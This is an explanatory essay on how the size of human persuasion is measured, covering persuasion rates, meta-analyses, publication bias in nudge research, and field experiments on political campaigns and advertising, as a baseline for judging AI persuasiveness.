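# What research on human persuasion implies about how persuasive AI can be

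## What counts as persuasion, and how is its size measured?

Persuasion is the use of communication to change what other people believe, favour or do. Worthington's *What is Persuasion?*, an open textbook, traces its study from Aristotle, who wrote at length on how to win over an audience, to the thousands of experiments that social scientists have run in recent decades. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and can write and converse, can now persuade people too, and scholars, governments and technology companies have warned that they could sway public opinion on a large scale. Judging that warning requires knowing how much people can persuade each other, and the answer depends a good deal on what a study counts as persuasion and how it measures it.

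### What the word covers

Worthington takes her account from the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe, who lists what the cases that nearly everyone would call persuasion have in common. The persuader tries to change someone's mind through communication and succeeds, and the other person has some freedom to refuse. It counts as persuasion whether or not that person then acts. For example, you persuade your roommate to lend you her textbook if you convince her that you will fail the exam without it, but not if you steal it. Threatening to evict her unless she hands it over is a borderline case, because she can refuse, but only by risking eviction.

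Economists draw a similar boundary. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2010), a review of field evidence on consumers, voters, donors and investors, defines a persuasive message as one whose sender has at least a potential interest in changing the receiver's behaviour. This definition excludes force and payment. In one of the reviewed experiments, by Bertrand and colleagues, a South African lender varied the letters it sent to previous clients. Adding a photograph of a woman raised the share who applied for a loan from 8.5% to 9.1%. Offering an interest rate of 4.5% instead of 6.5% raised it by the same amount. Only the photograph counts as persuasion under this definition, because the lower rate made the loan a better deal.

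O'Keefe's definition of persuasion includes only successful attempts. Anyone measuring persuasion has to drop that condition, because an average effect must also include the people the message didn't affect.

Persuasion is harder to distinguish from plain information. A station clerk who reads out the timetable does not care which train the traveller takes, and so informs without persuading. A tourist board that lists equally accurate facts about its beaches wants the traveller to come, and DellaVigna and Gentzkow count that as persuasion. Accurate information can still persuade because somebody chose which facts to include. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of nutrition labels, which may lead shoppers to choose food for health rather than taste simply because of the information they display.

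El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, divide persuasion into rational persuasion, which works through evidence and sound argument, and manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents the facts. They concede that the two are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite proven health benefits and shame the client's body in the same session. The usual measures of size ignore this distinction, so a ten-point shift counts the same whether good evidence or fear produced it.

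### Beliefs, attitudes and behaviour

A belief is what someone holds to be true, and an attitude is how far they favour or oppose something. Either can change without changing the other or what the person does. A voter may come to accept that a new rail line would cost half what she had feared, and still oppose it because it runs past her house. Her neighbour may favour the line but not vote.

Persuasion can change what people intend to do more than it changes what they do. *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1)*, a study of flu vaccination in Hong Kong, cites a review of 47 experiments in which a medium-to-large change in intentions produced only a small-to-medium change in behaviour. In *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions*, Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa (2024) compared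 ways of changing behaviour across many fields. Among interventions aimed at individuals, they ranked those targeting knowledge lowest for impact, and those targeting general skills and general attitudes next lowest. In *Reply to Dablander et al*, Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) agree with their critics that intentions are distinct from behaviour, but defend stronger intentions as a valid goal of climate research in their own right.

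Persuasion can also change behaviour a lot while barely changing attitudes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots talk to British adults about eight real petitions, while a control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. In the second of their two experiments, the persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points, but raised average support for the petition by a small amount, 0.15 standard deviations. Versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes more did not reliably collect more signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second.

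Correlations from so few data points are imprecise, and the first of those figures is compatible with a true value near 0.5. But a more direct comparison supports the same conclusion. Telling the model to rely on information about the issue had nearly three times the effect on support that other prompts had (0.20 against 0.07 standard deviations), but about the same effect on signing (12 points against 13). Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the two effects occurred in different people. Attitudes shifted mainly among those who had not supported the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from those who already did. Political scientists call it mobilisation when a campaign gets existing supporters to act, and a study that records only attitudes will miss most of it.

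### Points, standard deviations and persuasion rates

The basic measure is the persuasion effect, which is the average outcome among people who received a persuasive attempt minus the average among comparable people who did not. Researchers usually report it in percentage points, which can mean two different things. If the outcome is agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, a six-point effect could mean that everyone agreed slightly more, or that six people in a hundred moved from one end of the scale to the other. If the outcome is the share of people who support a policy, a six-point effect means six more supporters in every hundred people, but doesn't show how much anyone's view changed.

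The change in people's average attitude and the change in the share who support a policy can differ within one experiment. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) showed Americans a three-minute video in which a teacher argues for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees reserved for state residents. The video moved the average on an index of three five-point questions by 0.349 points, equivalent to just under 9 points on a 0–100 scale. On one of those questions, which asked about the lower fees, the share of people in support rose by about 13 percentage points.

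The standardised effect size, d, is the difference divided by the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how widely people's answers vary. It lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. But d depends on the audience as well as the message. If answers on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 30, a six-point shift is a d of 0.2. In a more uniform audience, with a standard deviation of 20, the same shift is a d of 0.3.

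Neither number takes account of how many people got the message, or of how many needed persuading in the first place. DellaVigna and Gentzkow therefore convert results, where they can, into a persuasion rate: of the people whom a message reached and who were not already convinced, the share it brought over. For an outcome with two values, such as voting or staying at home, the rate is

f = (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

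Here yT and yC are the shares of the treatment and control groups who take the action being studied, eT and eC are the shares of each group who got the message, and y0 is the share who would have acted with no message. The formula comes from a simple model where the people who act in any group are those who would have acted anyway plus those whom the message won over, so y = y0 + e × f × (1 − y0). Writing this equation for each group, subtracting one from the other and solving for f gives the formula.

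Suppose that canvassers set out to win support for a policy in a randomly chosen half of a town. They manage to speak to 75% of the people on their list and to nobody in the other half. Afterwards 46% of the treatment group support the policy, against 40% of the control group. Since nobody in the control group heard the canvassers, y0 is 40% too. Then

f = (0.46 − 0.40)/(0.75 − 0) × 1/(1 − 0.40) = 0.08 × 1.67 ≈ 0.13

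or about 13%. The same sum is easier to follow in heads. Out of every thousand people on the list the canvassers reach 750, of whom 450 were not already in favour. There are 60 more supporters than there would have been, and 60 out of 450 is 13%.

The correction can be much larger than that. DellaVigna and Gentzkow imagine a mailing that raises turnout by one percentage point. If only 10% of voters received it and 80% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 50%. The correction can also change which group appears easier to persuade. When a women's clothing retailer sent its customers 17 catalogues instead of 12, the share who bought something rose by 2.8 points among infrequent customers and by 2.3 points among frequent ones. But the persuasion rate was higher among frequent customers, at 6.9% against 4.2%, because most of them would have bought something anyway, which left few to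 persuade.

A persuasion rate depends on how many people were exposed to the message, and researchers often have to guess that number. Where nobody knows how many people read the catalogue, DellaVigna and Gentzkow assume that everyone did, which makes their figure a lower bound. In *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political rhetoric and its effect on donations, the same data give messages of blame a persuasion rate of 0.94% if they reached everyone they could have reached, and about 9.45% if they reached a tenth of those people.

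People also choose what to watch and whom to open the door to, and *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2018) includes that choice in its model. The published article concludes that the standard formula often overstates the true rate. In the canvassing example, suppose 30% of the people who opened the door would have supported the policy anyway, compared with 70% of those who stayed inside. The town-wide figure is still 40%, but 70 of every hundred people the canvassers spoke to could be persuaded, rather than 60, so the rate falls from 13% to about 11%.

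### Control groups, preregistration and timing

All of these measures need a comparison group. People's answers drift between surveys because of the news, boredom or second thoughts about the question. If the message is assigned at random, the control group drifts in the same way, and subtracting its change from the other group's removes the drift. Chen and colleagues showed their control group an unrelated video, so that both groups watched something. This design does less to correct for people's wish to please the researchers, since anyone who has just watched an appeal on behalf of immigrant students can guess which answer the researchers are hoping for.

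Chen and colleagues also preregistered their experiments, meaning that they recorded their planned outcomes and analysis before seeing the results. Without preregistration, a researcher who tests a useless message on twenty outcomes can expect one to pass the usual 5% significance test by luck, and may report only that one. Positive results are then more likely to be published, and this publication bias inflates the average effect across the literature.

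People's ratings of how persuasive they find a message cannot replace an experiment. Chen and colleagues point out that these ratings rarely correlate with the message's effect on attitudes, and they criticize OpenAI's risk assessment of its o1 model for relying mainly on such ratings.

The measured size of an effect also depends on when it is measured. The teacher's video produced a 13-point gain, of which about 5 points remained a month later. The effect on the three-question index fell proportionally less, from 0.349 to 0.196, so more than half remained. Only about two thirds of the original 5,198 participants answered the later survey. Such dropout is a common weakness of delayed measurement, and researchers have to check that the people who came back resemble those who did not.

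### Forced and natural exposure

In a survey experiment, researchers assign messages to people inside a study, usually paid participants. In a field experiment, people encounter the message in ordinary life, on the doorstep or in the post, and can ignore it. A survey experiment therefore shows how far people's views move once they attend to a message. It doesn't show how hard it is to get their attention, which matters because in the political scientist John Zaller's model of opinion, a person must receive a message before accepting it.

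Little is known about how much of an effect measured in a survey persists outside it. Chen and colleagues asked 17 academics and campaign practitioners to estimate how much of the effects would carry over to unskippable YouTube advertisements. The 12 who answered gave a median guess of roughly 14%, with a range from 1% to 60%. To be cautious, Chen and colleagues used 1% in their own cost calculations.

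Some arithmetic shows what this does to an impressive result. Take a message that wins over 10 people in every hundred under forced exposure. Say that a campaign gets it in front of 5% of the public, and that 15% of the effect survives outside the survey, which is close to the median guess. The effect on public opinion is then

10 × 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.075 percentage points

In a country of 10 million adults, 500,000 people see the message. The survey result would predict 50,000 converts among them, and the campaign gets 7,500. With the experts' lowest and highest guesses in place of 15%, the number runs from 500 to 30,000. (Part of the discount is inattention, so anyone who repeats the sum should take care not to subtract the same inattention again in the exposure figure.)

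An effect of this size is also very hard to detect. With opinion split roughly in half, a simple experiment on the general public would need about seven million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.075 points. Field studies that find no effect have therefore often ruled out only a large one. When a survey experiment finds an effect of 10 points, that is the effect on people who were paying attention to the message.

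### Why a human baseline is needed

Suppose a company reports that its chatbot moved people by 10 points. The figure may come from a 0–100 scale or from a count of supporters. It may have been measured a minute or a month after the conversation, on a question people had argued about for years or one they had never considered. Any of these differences can change the number severalfold, even if the chatbot is the same. Interpreting the figure therefore requires a comparison group of humans who attempted the same task with the same kind of audience and the same scale. Chen and colleagues note that studies of chatbots in conversation typically lack one. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) provide one in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which compares AI and five groups of human persuaders, from random online workers to coached debating champions, against a common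 control condition.

When a study compares AI with human persuaders, the choice of humans matters, because an online worker on an hourly wage is much easier to outperform than a champion debater with weeks to prepare. It matters just as much that the humans work under the same conditions as the AI. A canvasser's effect on strangers at the door, measured weeks later, can't be compared with a chatbot's effect on paid volunteers, measured right after the conversation.

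## How much does a single message usually change minds?

The broadest evidence on human persuaders comes from meta-analyses, which pool many studies of the same question. In 2018 Rains, Levine and Weber summarised 149 meta-analyses of communication research, covering more than 60 years and over eight million participants. The average effect was a correlation (r) of 0.21, and three quarters of the meta-analyses reported less than 0.29. For two groups of equal size, an r of 0.21 equals a difference of about 0.43 standard deviations (d), a little under the 0.5 conventionally called medium.

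That figure covers communication research in general, and the effects of persuasive messages are probably smaller. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, cite a median of 0.13 from the same review and say it parallels their own result.

### Choosing between two versions of a message

O'Keefe and Hoeken collected 30 meta-analyses, each about one choice in writing a message, such as whether to tell a story or mention the other side's arguments. Together these cover 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. The median effect of choosing the better option was an r of 0.10. If persuasiveness were scored like IQ, they point out, this would be a difference of three points.

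These figures compare one message with another, so they don't show how persuasive either message is. Two messages could differ little because both work well or because neither works. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* reports a series of experiments from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. All four messages tested made people more willing to follow public health guidelines than no message did, but none consistently did better than a standard public health message.

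The average advantage is also unreliable. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated a 95% prediction interval for each choice, which is the range where the effect in a new, similar study should fall. (The more familiar confidence interval shows only where the average is likely to be.) For 28 of the 30 choices the interval included zero, so the option that is better on average could easily be worse the next time. Some of their results:

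| Design choice | Studies | Average r | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided rather than one-sided message | 107 | 0.00 | −0.28 to 0.27 |
| Stressing gains rather than losses | 165 | 0.02 | −0.15 to 0.18 |
| Story rather than no story | 34 | 0.07 | −0.11 to 0.24 |
| Strong rather than weak threat | 48 | 0.10 | −0.40 to 0.55 |
| Humour rather than no humour | 58 | 0.12 | −0.30 to 0.50 |
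| More rather than less evidence | 31 | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.40 |

The two choices that reliably helped were giving more evidence and using a sales technique called disrupt-then-reframe. The research on disrupt-then-reframe consists of 14 studies with 1,106 participants in total.

O'Keefe and Hoeken found little evidence that averaging over all audiences hides large effects of design choices such as humour, which might work on some people and not others. For each design choice with enough studies, they picked the condition with the largest average effect, and it typically raised r by only 0.06. Combining two conditions raised it by 0.07, though only nine of the 30 choices had enough studies to test this. The prediction intervals nearly always still included zero. They concede that researchers may have looked at the wrong conditions, since most of those studied are surface features that are easy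 to code.

### How publication bias inflates the average

Even these small averages may be too high. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculate that a study needs 780 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a true r of 0.10. The median study in their collection had 161, which gives it about a one in four chance. At that size, a result is statistically significant only if the observed r is at least about 0.155, well above the true value. If journals published only significant results, the published average would be about 0.20, twice the true value, even if no researcher had been dishonest.

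The best-documented case is the research on nudges, which change how a choice is presented without removing any of the options. Some nudges are messages, such as a letter that compares a household's energy use with its neighbours'. Others, such as enrolling people in a scheme by default, involve no persuasion in the ordinary sense. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled more than 200 studies and found an average d of 0.45, which they later corrected to 0.43. The smaller studies reported larger effects, as we would expect if small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. In their original calculations, assuming moderate publication bias lowered the average to 0.31, and assuming severe bias lowered it to 0.03. They thought the evidence for severe bias was only partial, and concluded that nudging works.

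*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the data with a method that combines many models of publication bias and gives most weight to those that best predict the data. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. The title overstates the result, because a second analysis, which used only the most precise estimate from each study, gave an average of 0.11 and weak evidence that the effect is real. The result is much clearer for nudges that give people information, which are the most similar to persuasion. Their average effect fell from 0.25 to zero in both analyses, and in the first, the data were about 34 times more likely if the average effect was zero than if it wasn't. The evidence was inconclusive for nudges that rearrange the options, such as defaults.

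*What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a Replication Index blog post, objects to this reanalysis and to another, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022), for which it gives an adjusted average of −0.01. Both methods assume that the true effects of nudges follow a symmetrical bell curve. Since 91% of the recorded effects are positive, a curve centred near zero implies that a great many negative results are missing. The same data would also fit if most nudges do almost nothing, a few do a lot, and hardly any do harm. The models can't distinguish between these two possibilities, and under the second the average would be above zero.

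This criticism is fair, but the post's own alternative is less convincing. It averages only the positive half of the bell curves from the two reanalyses, which gives a d of 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model. But the positive half of any bell curve centred on zero has a positive average. With the spreads the post reports (standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.5), that average would be 0.24 or 0.40 even if nudges had no effect on average. Someone choosing a nudge without knowing which half it belongs to can't expect an effect that large. The figures do show that some nudges may work well, and Maier and colleagues accept this too, since they found real variation between nudges in nearly every field.

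Statistical corrections for missing studies always depend on assumptions about what is missing, so it is better to have a complete set of trials. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares nudge trials in academic journals with every trial run by two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States, teams that run such trials for governments. The two units had run 126 trials covering 23 million people. The average nudge raised the share of people who took the desired action by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials, but by only 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials.

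DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the gap, or roughly 5 of the 7.3 points. Most of the rest comes from differences in what the nudges tried to change and how. The nudge units' figure also allows a rough check on the statistical corrections. Their 1.4-point increase was 8% of the control group's rate, so that rate was about 17.5%. On that base, 1.4 points is a d of about 0.04, the same as Maier and colleagues' corrected average. The exact match is partly luck, because the two sets of trials contain different nudges, but both estimates are far below 0.43. An effect this small can still be worthwhile, because a letter that works this well would get an extra 14,000 people to act if sent to a million.

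### Can anyone tell which messages will work?

If messages differ in their effects, it helps a persuader to know in advance which ones work best. The easiest way to predict this is to ask people how persuasive they find each message, which is how the COVID-19 experiments began. Participants in two pretests rated several messages as significantly more persuasive than the standard one, but the researchers did not find the same advantage when they measured what people intended to do.

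*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* likewise describes earlier research as showing that messages people like are often also persuasive, but that making a message more likeable does not necessarily change more attitudes. One likely reason is that people tend to rate a message highly when they already agree with it, which leaves little room for their attitudes to change. Another is that rating a message involves predicting one's own or other people's reactions, which people may be bad at.

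Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, tested whether professionals can tell which messages will work. They used 172 written messages from campaigners on 21 issues, such as student debt and border security. One argued for legalising marijuana by citing a poll in which 66% of Americans were in favour. The researchers first measured the messages' effects in a survey experiment with 23,167 people, then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict the results.

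Political practitioners and members of the public both did barely better than chance at predicting which messages persuade, according to Yale University's press release on the study, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). The public expected larger effects than the practitioners did, but once the researchers allowed for this, the practitioners were not meaningfully better at telling which messages worked. Neither more experienced practitioners nor experts on the issue in question did better than the others. Of the practitioners, 91% said they were directly involved in developing messages.

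Part of the difficulty may be that the messages' effects were hard to tell apart. The study collected 67,215 answers, at most about 390 per message, so the measured effect of each message was uncertain. If the effects of two messages on student debt differ by a point or two, even a very good judge will often seem to rank them wrongly.

Experts have done better in some other tests. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople predicted the effects of seven messages about masks. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, and the predictions correlated with the results, but every group expected larger effects than the messages had. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) compares experts' forecasts, including forecasts for 53 nudges meant to get gym members to exercise more, with crude rules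 such as assuming that no nudge has any effect. The experts did not beat the simple models.

When DellaVigna and Linos asked academics and practitioners to predict the average effect of the nudge units' trials, most guessed too high, but people who worked on nudges themselves were almost exactly right. This is presumably because they see the trials that fail as well as the ones that get published. However, predicting the average effect is a different skill from choosing which message to send, which is what campaigns hire consultants to do.

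### Why the spread matters as well as the average

Researchers have paid much more attention to averages than to the variation around them. *Unresolved heterogeneity in meta-analysis* examined meta-analyses in four leading communication journals and found unexplained variation between studies throughout, though the meta-analyses mainly reported means. The average is what matters to a persuader who sends one message without testing it, but the variation can matter more to one who can test many messages and keep the best.

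Suppose messages for a cause win over 3 in 100 people on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between messages. A persuader who writes ten messages and somehow knows which is best can expect to win over about 6 in 100 people, compared with 3 for a message picked at random. If the standard deviation were only half a point, the best of ten would be expected to win over fewer than 4 in 100, so writing the other nine would gain little.

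In practice the persuader has to find the best message by experiment. If they test ten messages on 625 people each, and opinion is split roughly in half, each result has a standard error of about 2 points. The top-scoring message will owe its result partly to luck, so its measured effect will average about 7.4 points but its true effect only about 5.2. The same thing happens when journals select the most impressive studies. A true effect of 5.2 points is still a large improvement on 3, and finding it takes 6,250 participants. Testing a hundred messages would take 62,500 participants and raise the expected true effect to about 6.5 points, so the returns diminish quickly. American campaigns already test messages this way. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyses an archive of 617 advertisements that campaigns tested in 2018 and 2020.

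All of this assumes that a message that wins the test will also win in the campaign. The wide prediction intervals in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review are a reason to doubt that. They come from studies with different topics and audiences, and a persuader can't exploit variation that changes from one occasion to the next. In the COVID-19 experiments, a message appealing to reciprocity looked better than the standard one at first. When the researchers repeated the study about two weeks later, under nearly identical conditions, the advantage was no longer significant. They could not say whether the first result was a fluke or Americans had made up their minds in the meantime.

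## Do political campaigns and advertising change votes and purchases?

In 1940 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues repeatedly interviewed 600 residents of Erie County, Ohio, during the presidential campaign. Their book, *The People's Choice*, reported that only about 8% switched from one party's candidate to the other's. For about half, the campaign reinforced a choice they had already made. Joseph Klapper's review of mass media research, *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960), likewise concluded that the media mostly reinforce existing opinions. Scholars call this the minimal-effects view. Neither book used randomised experiments with real campaigns, so neither could rule out that both sides' campaigns worked but cancelled each other out.

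### Forty-nine field experiments

By the 2000s most reviews had rejected the minimal-effects view. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, revived it in a strong form. They pooled 40 studies, most of them randomised, and added nine of their own. In a typical study, a real campaign wrote to, phoned, visited or advertised to some voters but not others, and the researchers compared how the two groups voted or planned to vote.

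In the earlier studies, contact within two months of a general election had an average effect of 0.13 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55), so the campaigns persuaded about one in 800 of the voters they reached, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading.

That average depends heavily on one study. A meta-analysis gives the most weight to the most precise estimates, and judging by the published confidence intervals, a single mail experiment by Alan Gerber accounts for about 72% of the weight. Without it, the average would be about 0.4 points, with an interval from roughly −0.4 to 1.2. That interval still includes zero, but also effects large enough to be useful to a campaign.

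The earlier evidence was weakest on personal contact, which most researchers would expect to work best. Kalla and Broockman therefore ran their own studies with Working America, a canvassing organisation affiliated with the American labour federation AFL-CIO. The organisation first recruited voters by post into an online survey on many subjects, so that they would be less likely to connect the survey with the canvassing. Canvassers then visited these voters with either a persuasive script or an unrelated one. When using the persuasive script, they asked which issue mattered most to the voter and then went through the candidates' records on it. Only people who had opened the door got the follow-up survey.

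Randomised experiments in the last two months of the 2016 campaign found an average effect of about −0.25 points, give or take two points. Across all studies, old and new, of calls and visits made late in a campaign, the average effect is 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66. So the data rule out a large effect of personal contact, but are consistent with either a one-point effect or none.

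The same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary, so its weak general-election results weren't simply due to bad canvassing. Kalla and Broockman attribute the difference to party labels. In a general election, most voters already know from the label whom to prefer, and by the last weeks they have heard both sides' arguments in the news. Primaries and ballot measures have no such label. Campaign contact moved votes by an average of 3.2 points on ballot measures, with an interval from 1.4 to 5.0, and by an average of 4.5 points in primaries. Kalla and Broockman call both effects clearly significant, but the interval they print for primaries runs from −1.4 to 10.4, which includes zero.

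### Two exceptions in general elections

Early contact sometimes worked. Four studies measured it more than once, and three of them also tried the same kind of contact again near the election. The figures are effects in percentage points:

| Campaign | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured again later | Late contact, measured at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailers, state legislature | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
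| Television, governor of Texas | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing, US Senate in Ohio | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, state legislature in Washington | 5.8 | 1.9 | not measured |

All four early effects were statistically significant, and none of the later figures was. The effect of the Texas advertisements disappeared within a week. The evidence that late contact fails is weaker than it looks in the table, because each figure in the last column has a standard error of about two points. The gap between early and late contact is statistically significant only in Ohio. Still, the gains a campaign measures when it tests its canvassing in the summer are unlikely to last until November.

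The other exception occurs when a campaign faces an unusual opponent and does a lot of research to find voters it can persuade. Before the 2008 Senate election in Oregon, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters to find those who agreed with it. Many of them didn't know that the sitting Republican senator often voted the other way. The group sent these voters a mailer about his record, which moved their votes by 3.9 points. Most voters don't answer surveys, so campaigns can rarely choose their audience this way.

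Working America chose its audience another way, by running experiments early in the 2016 campaign to see who responded and then sending its canvassers to similar voters. According to Kalla and Broockman's summary for campaigners, *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, this gained an extra 5.6 votes per hundred conversations in the presidential race in one state. That estimate does not come from a randomised comparison, and in their main article Kalla and Broockman caution that all the late successes could be flukes. They also leave open whether better methods, such as the longer doorstep conversations discussed in the next section, would work.

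### What a campaign advertisement does

Field experiments with television advertisements are expensive and therefore rare, so most of the evidence on individual advertisements comes from survey experiments. *The small effects of political advertising are small* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 survey experiments, which tested 49 campaign advertisements on 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks, some participants saw one or two current campaign advertisements and others saw an advertisement for car insurance.

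On average, an advertisement moved people's rating of the candidate it promoted or attacked by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. These effects were measured in survey experiments, so the effects on viewers at home should be smaller.

Coppock and colleagues found little sign that messages work well on the right audience and badly on everyone else, which is a common explanation for small average effects. Attack messages did about as well as promotional ones, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded to a similar degree.

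However, the data don't show that all advertisements are equally effective. The estimated standard deviation of the effects on voting intentions was 2 points, nearly three times the average effect. The article also reports a p-value of 0.96 for one of its four tests for differences, which *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, on Coppock's website, corrects to 0.0961. With the correction, all four p-values are below 0.1 and one is 0.0002. The other three are still above the usual 5% threshold, so the conclusion formally stands, but the support for it is weaker than it appeared.

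The archive of 617 advertisements mentioned in the previous section allows a more precise answer. It includes every survey test of video advertisements that one company ran for Democratic and allied campaigns, so publication bias isn't a concern. The average effect on voting intentions was 2.3 points in the 2018 elections, which had no presidential race. In 2020 it was 1.2 points for lower offices and 0.8 points for president. The standard deviations of the true effects were 1.5, 0.5 and 0.3 points, respectively. An advertisement one standard deviation better than average was therefore about 50% more effective, which added only 0.3 points in the presidential race.

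Picking the better advertisements in advance is difficult. The researchers who analysed the archive tested features that theorists and campaigners consider important, such as a negative tone, new facts or an ordinary citizen as the speaker. Almost none of the features that predicted an advertisement's success in one set of elections did so in the others.

The researchers then simulated Senate campaigns with media budgets of $500,000 to $5 million, starting from an earlier estimate that television wins a vote for about $200. If advertisements vary as much as those in the archive, a campaign should spend 10–13% of its media budget on producing and testing alternatives. Rich campaigns gain the most because they can afford to test more advertisements and show the best one to more people. In the simulation, they won each vote for about $50 less than small campaigns did. These results assume that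 an advertisement that does 50% better in a survey also does 50% better on air, which the researchers believe nobody has tested.

### Removing the advertisements altogether

Each of these experiments measured the effect of one or two more advertisements on people who had probably seen many already. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of removing all political advertisements from people's feeds. Meta did this for randomly chosen participants during the last six weeks before the 2020 US election. The study had 36,906 participants on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. The average Facebook user in the control group saw 23 political advertisements a week.

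Removing the political advertisements had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout, donations or people's opinion of Donald Trump. This may be partly because relatively few of the advertisements were meant to persuade. Of the presidential advertisements the control group saw on Facebook, 46% were requests for donations and 26% were attempts to persuade. Most also went to people who already supported the party behind them.

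For votes, the result is less conclusive than "no detectable effect" suggests. Allcott and colleagues estimate that the Facebook advertisements gained each party 2 net votes per hundred of its own supporters, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.2. (A voter who switches sides counts as two net votes, because one party loses a vote and the other gains one.) At the top of that range, $1,000 of advertising would gain 30 votes, compared with about six in an earlier study of television. The advertisements might therefore have barely affected the election and still have been good value for the campaigns.

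Most of these figures rely on what people say in surveys. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) avoided this problem by assigning online advertisements to whole precincts and comparing the official results. The effect on the Democratic vote share was again small.

### Television advertising and sales

Shops record every sale, so the effect of advertising should be easier to measure in commerce than in politics. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) studied 288 brands of packaged consumer goods. American television markets follow county lines, so neighbouring counties can see different amounts of advertising for the same brand, and the study compared sales in these counties.

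For the median brand, doubling the advertising would raise sales by about 1%. For about two thirds of brands, the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier studies had reported much larger effects, which may reflect publication bias. For more than 80% of the brands, the last dollar spent on advertising lost money, and only about a third made a profit on their advertising as a whole. These were established brands, so we can't infer much from these results about the launch of an unknown product.

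Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, suggest that firms may keep paying for advertising that loses money because most of them can't tell that it does. They analysed 25 large experiments with online advertising for American retailers and financial firms. The median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. A firm with such a result could have lost half its money or made a 50% profit.

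Advertising's effect on purchases is hard to measure because people's spending varies by far more than an advertisement costs. Suppose a retailer's customers spend $7 each on average during a campaign, with a standard deviation of $75 because most buy nothing and a few buy a lot. The campaign costs 14 cents per customer, and half of each dollar of sales is profit. It breaks even if it raises sales by 28 cents per customer, and earns a 25% return if it raises them by 35 cents. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 35-cent increase, the retailer needs to compare about 720,000 people who are shown the ads with as many who aren't. To tell a 25% return from breaking even, it has to detect a difference of 7 cents, which takes about 18 million people in each group.

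Lewis and Rao's results indicate that buyers of advertising mostly don't know how well it works. This undermines the common argument that advertising must be persuasive because companies and campaigns spend billions on it. The same results also make it hard to show that the money is wasted.

### Does small mean unimportant?

A small effect can decide a close race. In 2016 Donald Trump won Michigan by 10,704 votes out of about 4.8 million. Suppose his opponent's campaign had contacted another 2.4 million Michigan voters in the last two months, and that everyone it won over had been planning to vote for Trump. If it had won over one in 800, or about 3,000 people, his lead would have shrunk by about 6,000 votes, which isn't enough to change the result. If it had won over one in 175, or about 13,700 people, it would have won the state. Kalla and Broockman's data are compatible with both rates,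 and with no effect. Most of their experiments measured the effect of a single contact, and Kalla and Broockman accept that many effects too small to detect could add up.

In that example only one side makes the extra effort, but opposing campaigns may cancel out. This was a common objection to the early minimal-effects studies. It doesn't explain the result of a randomised experiment, because the opponent doesn't know who is in the treatment group and so can't target a reply at them. In the election as a whole, though, if two campaigns each win 10,000 voters from the other, the result is the same as if neither had campaigned. If one of them stops, it falls 20,000 votes behind, so both sides may need to advertise even when advertising seems to change nothing.

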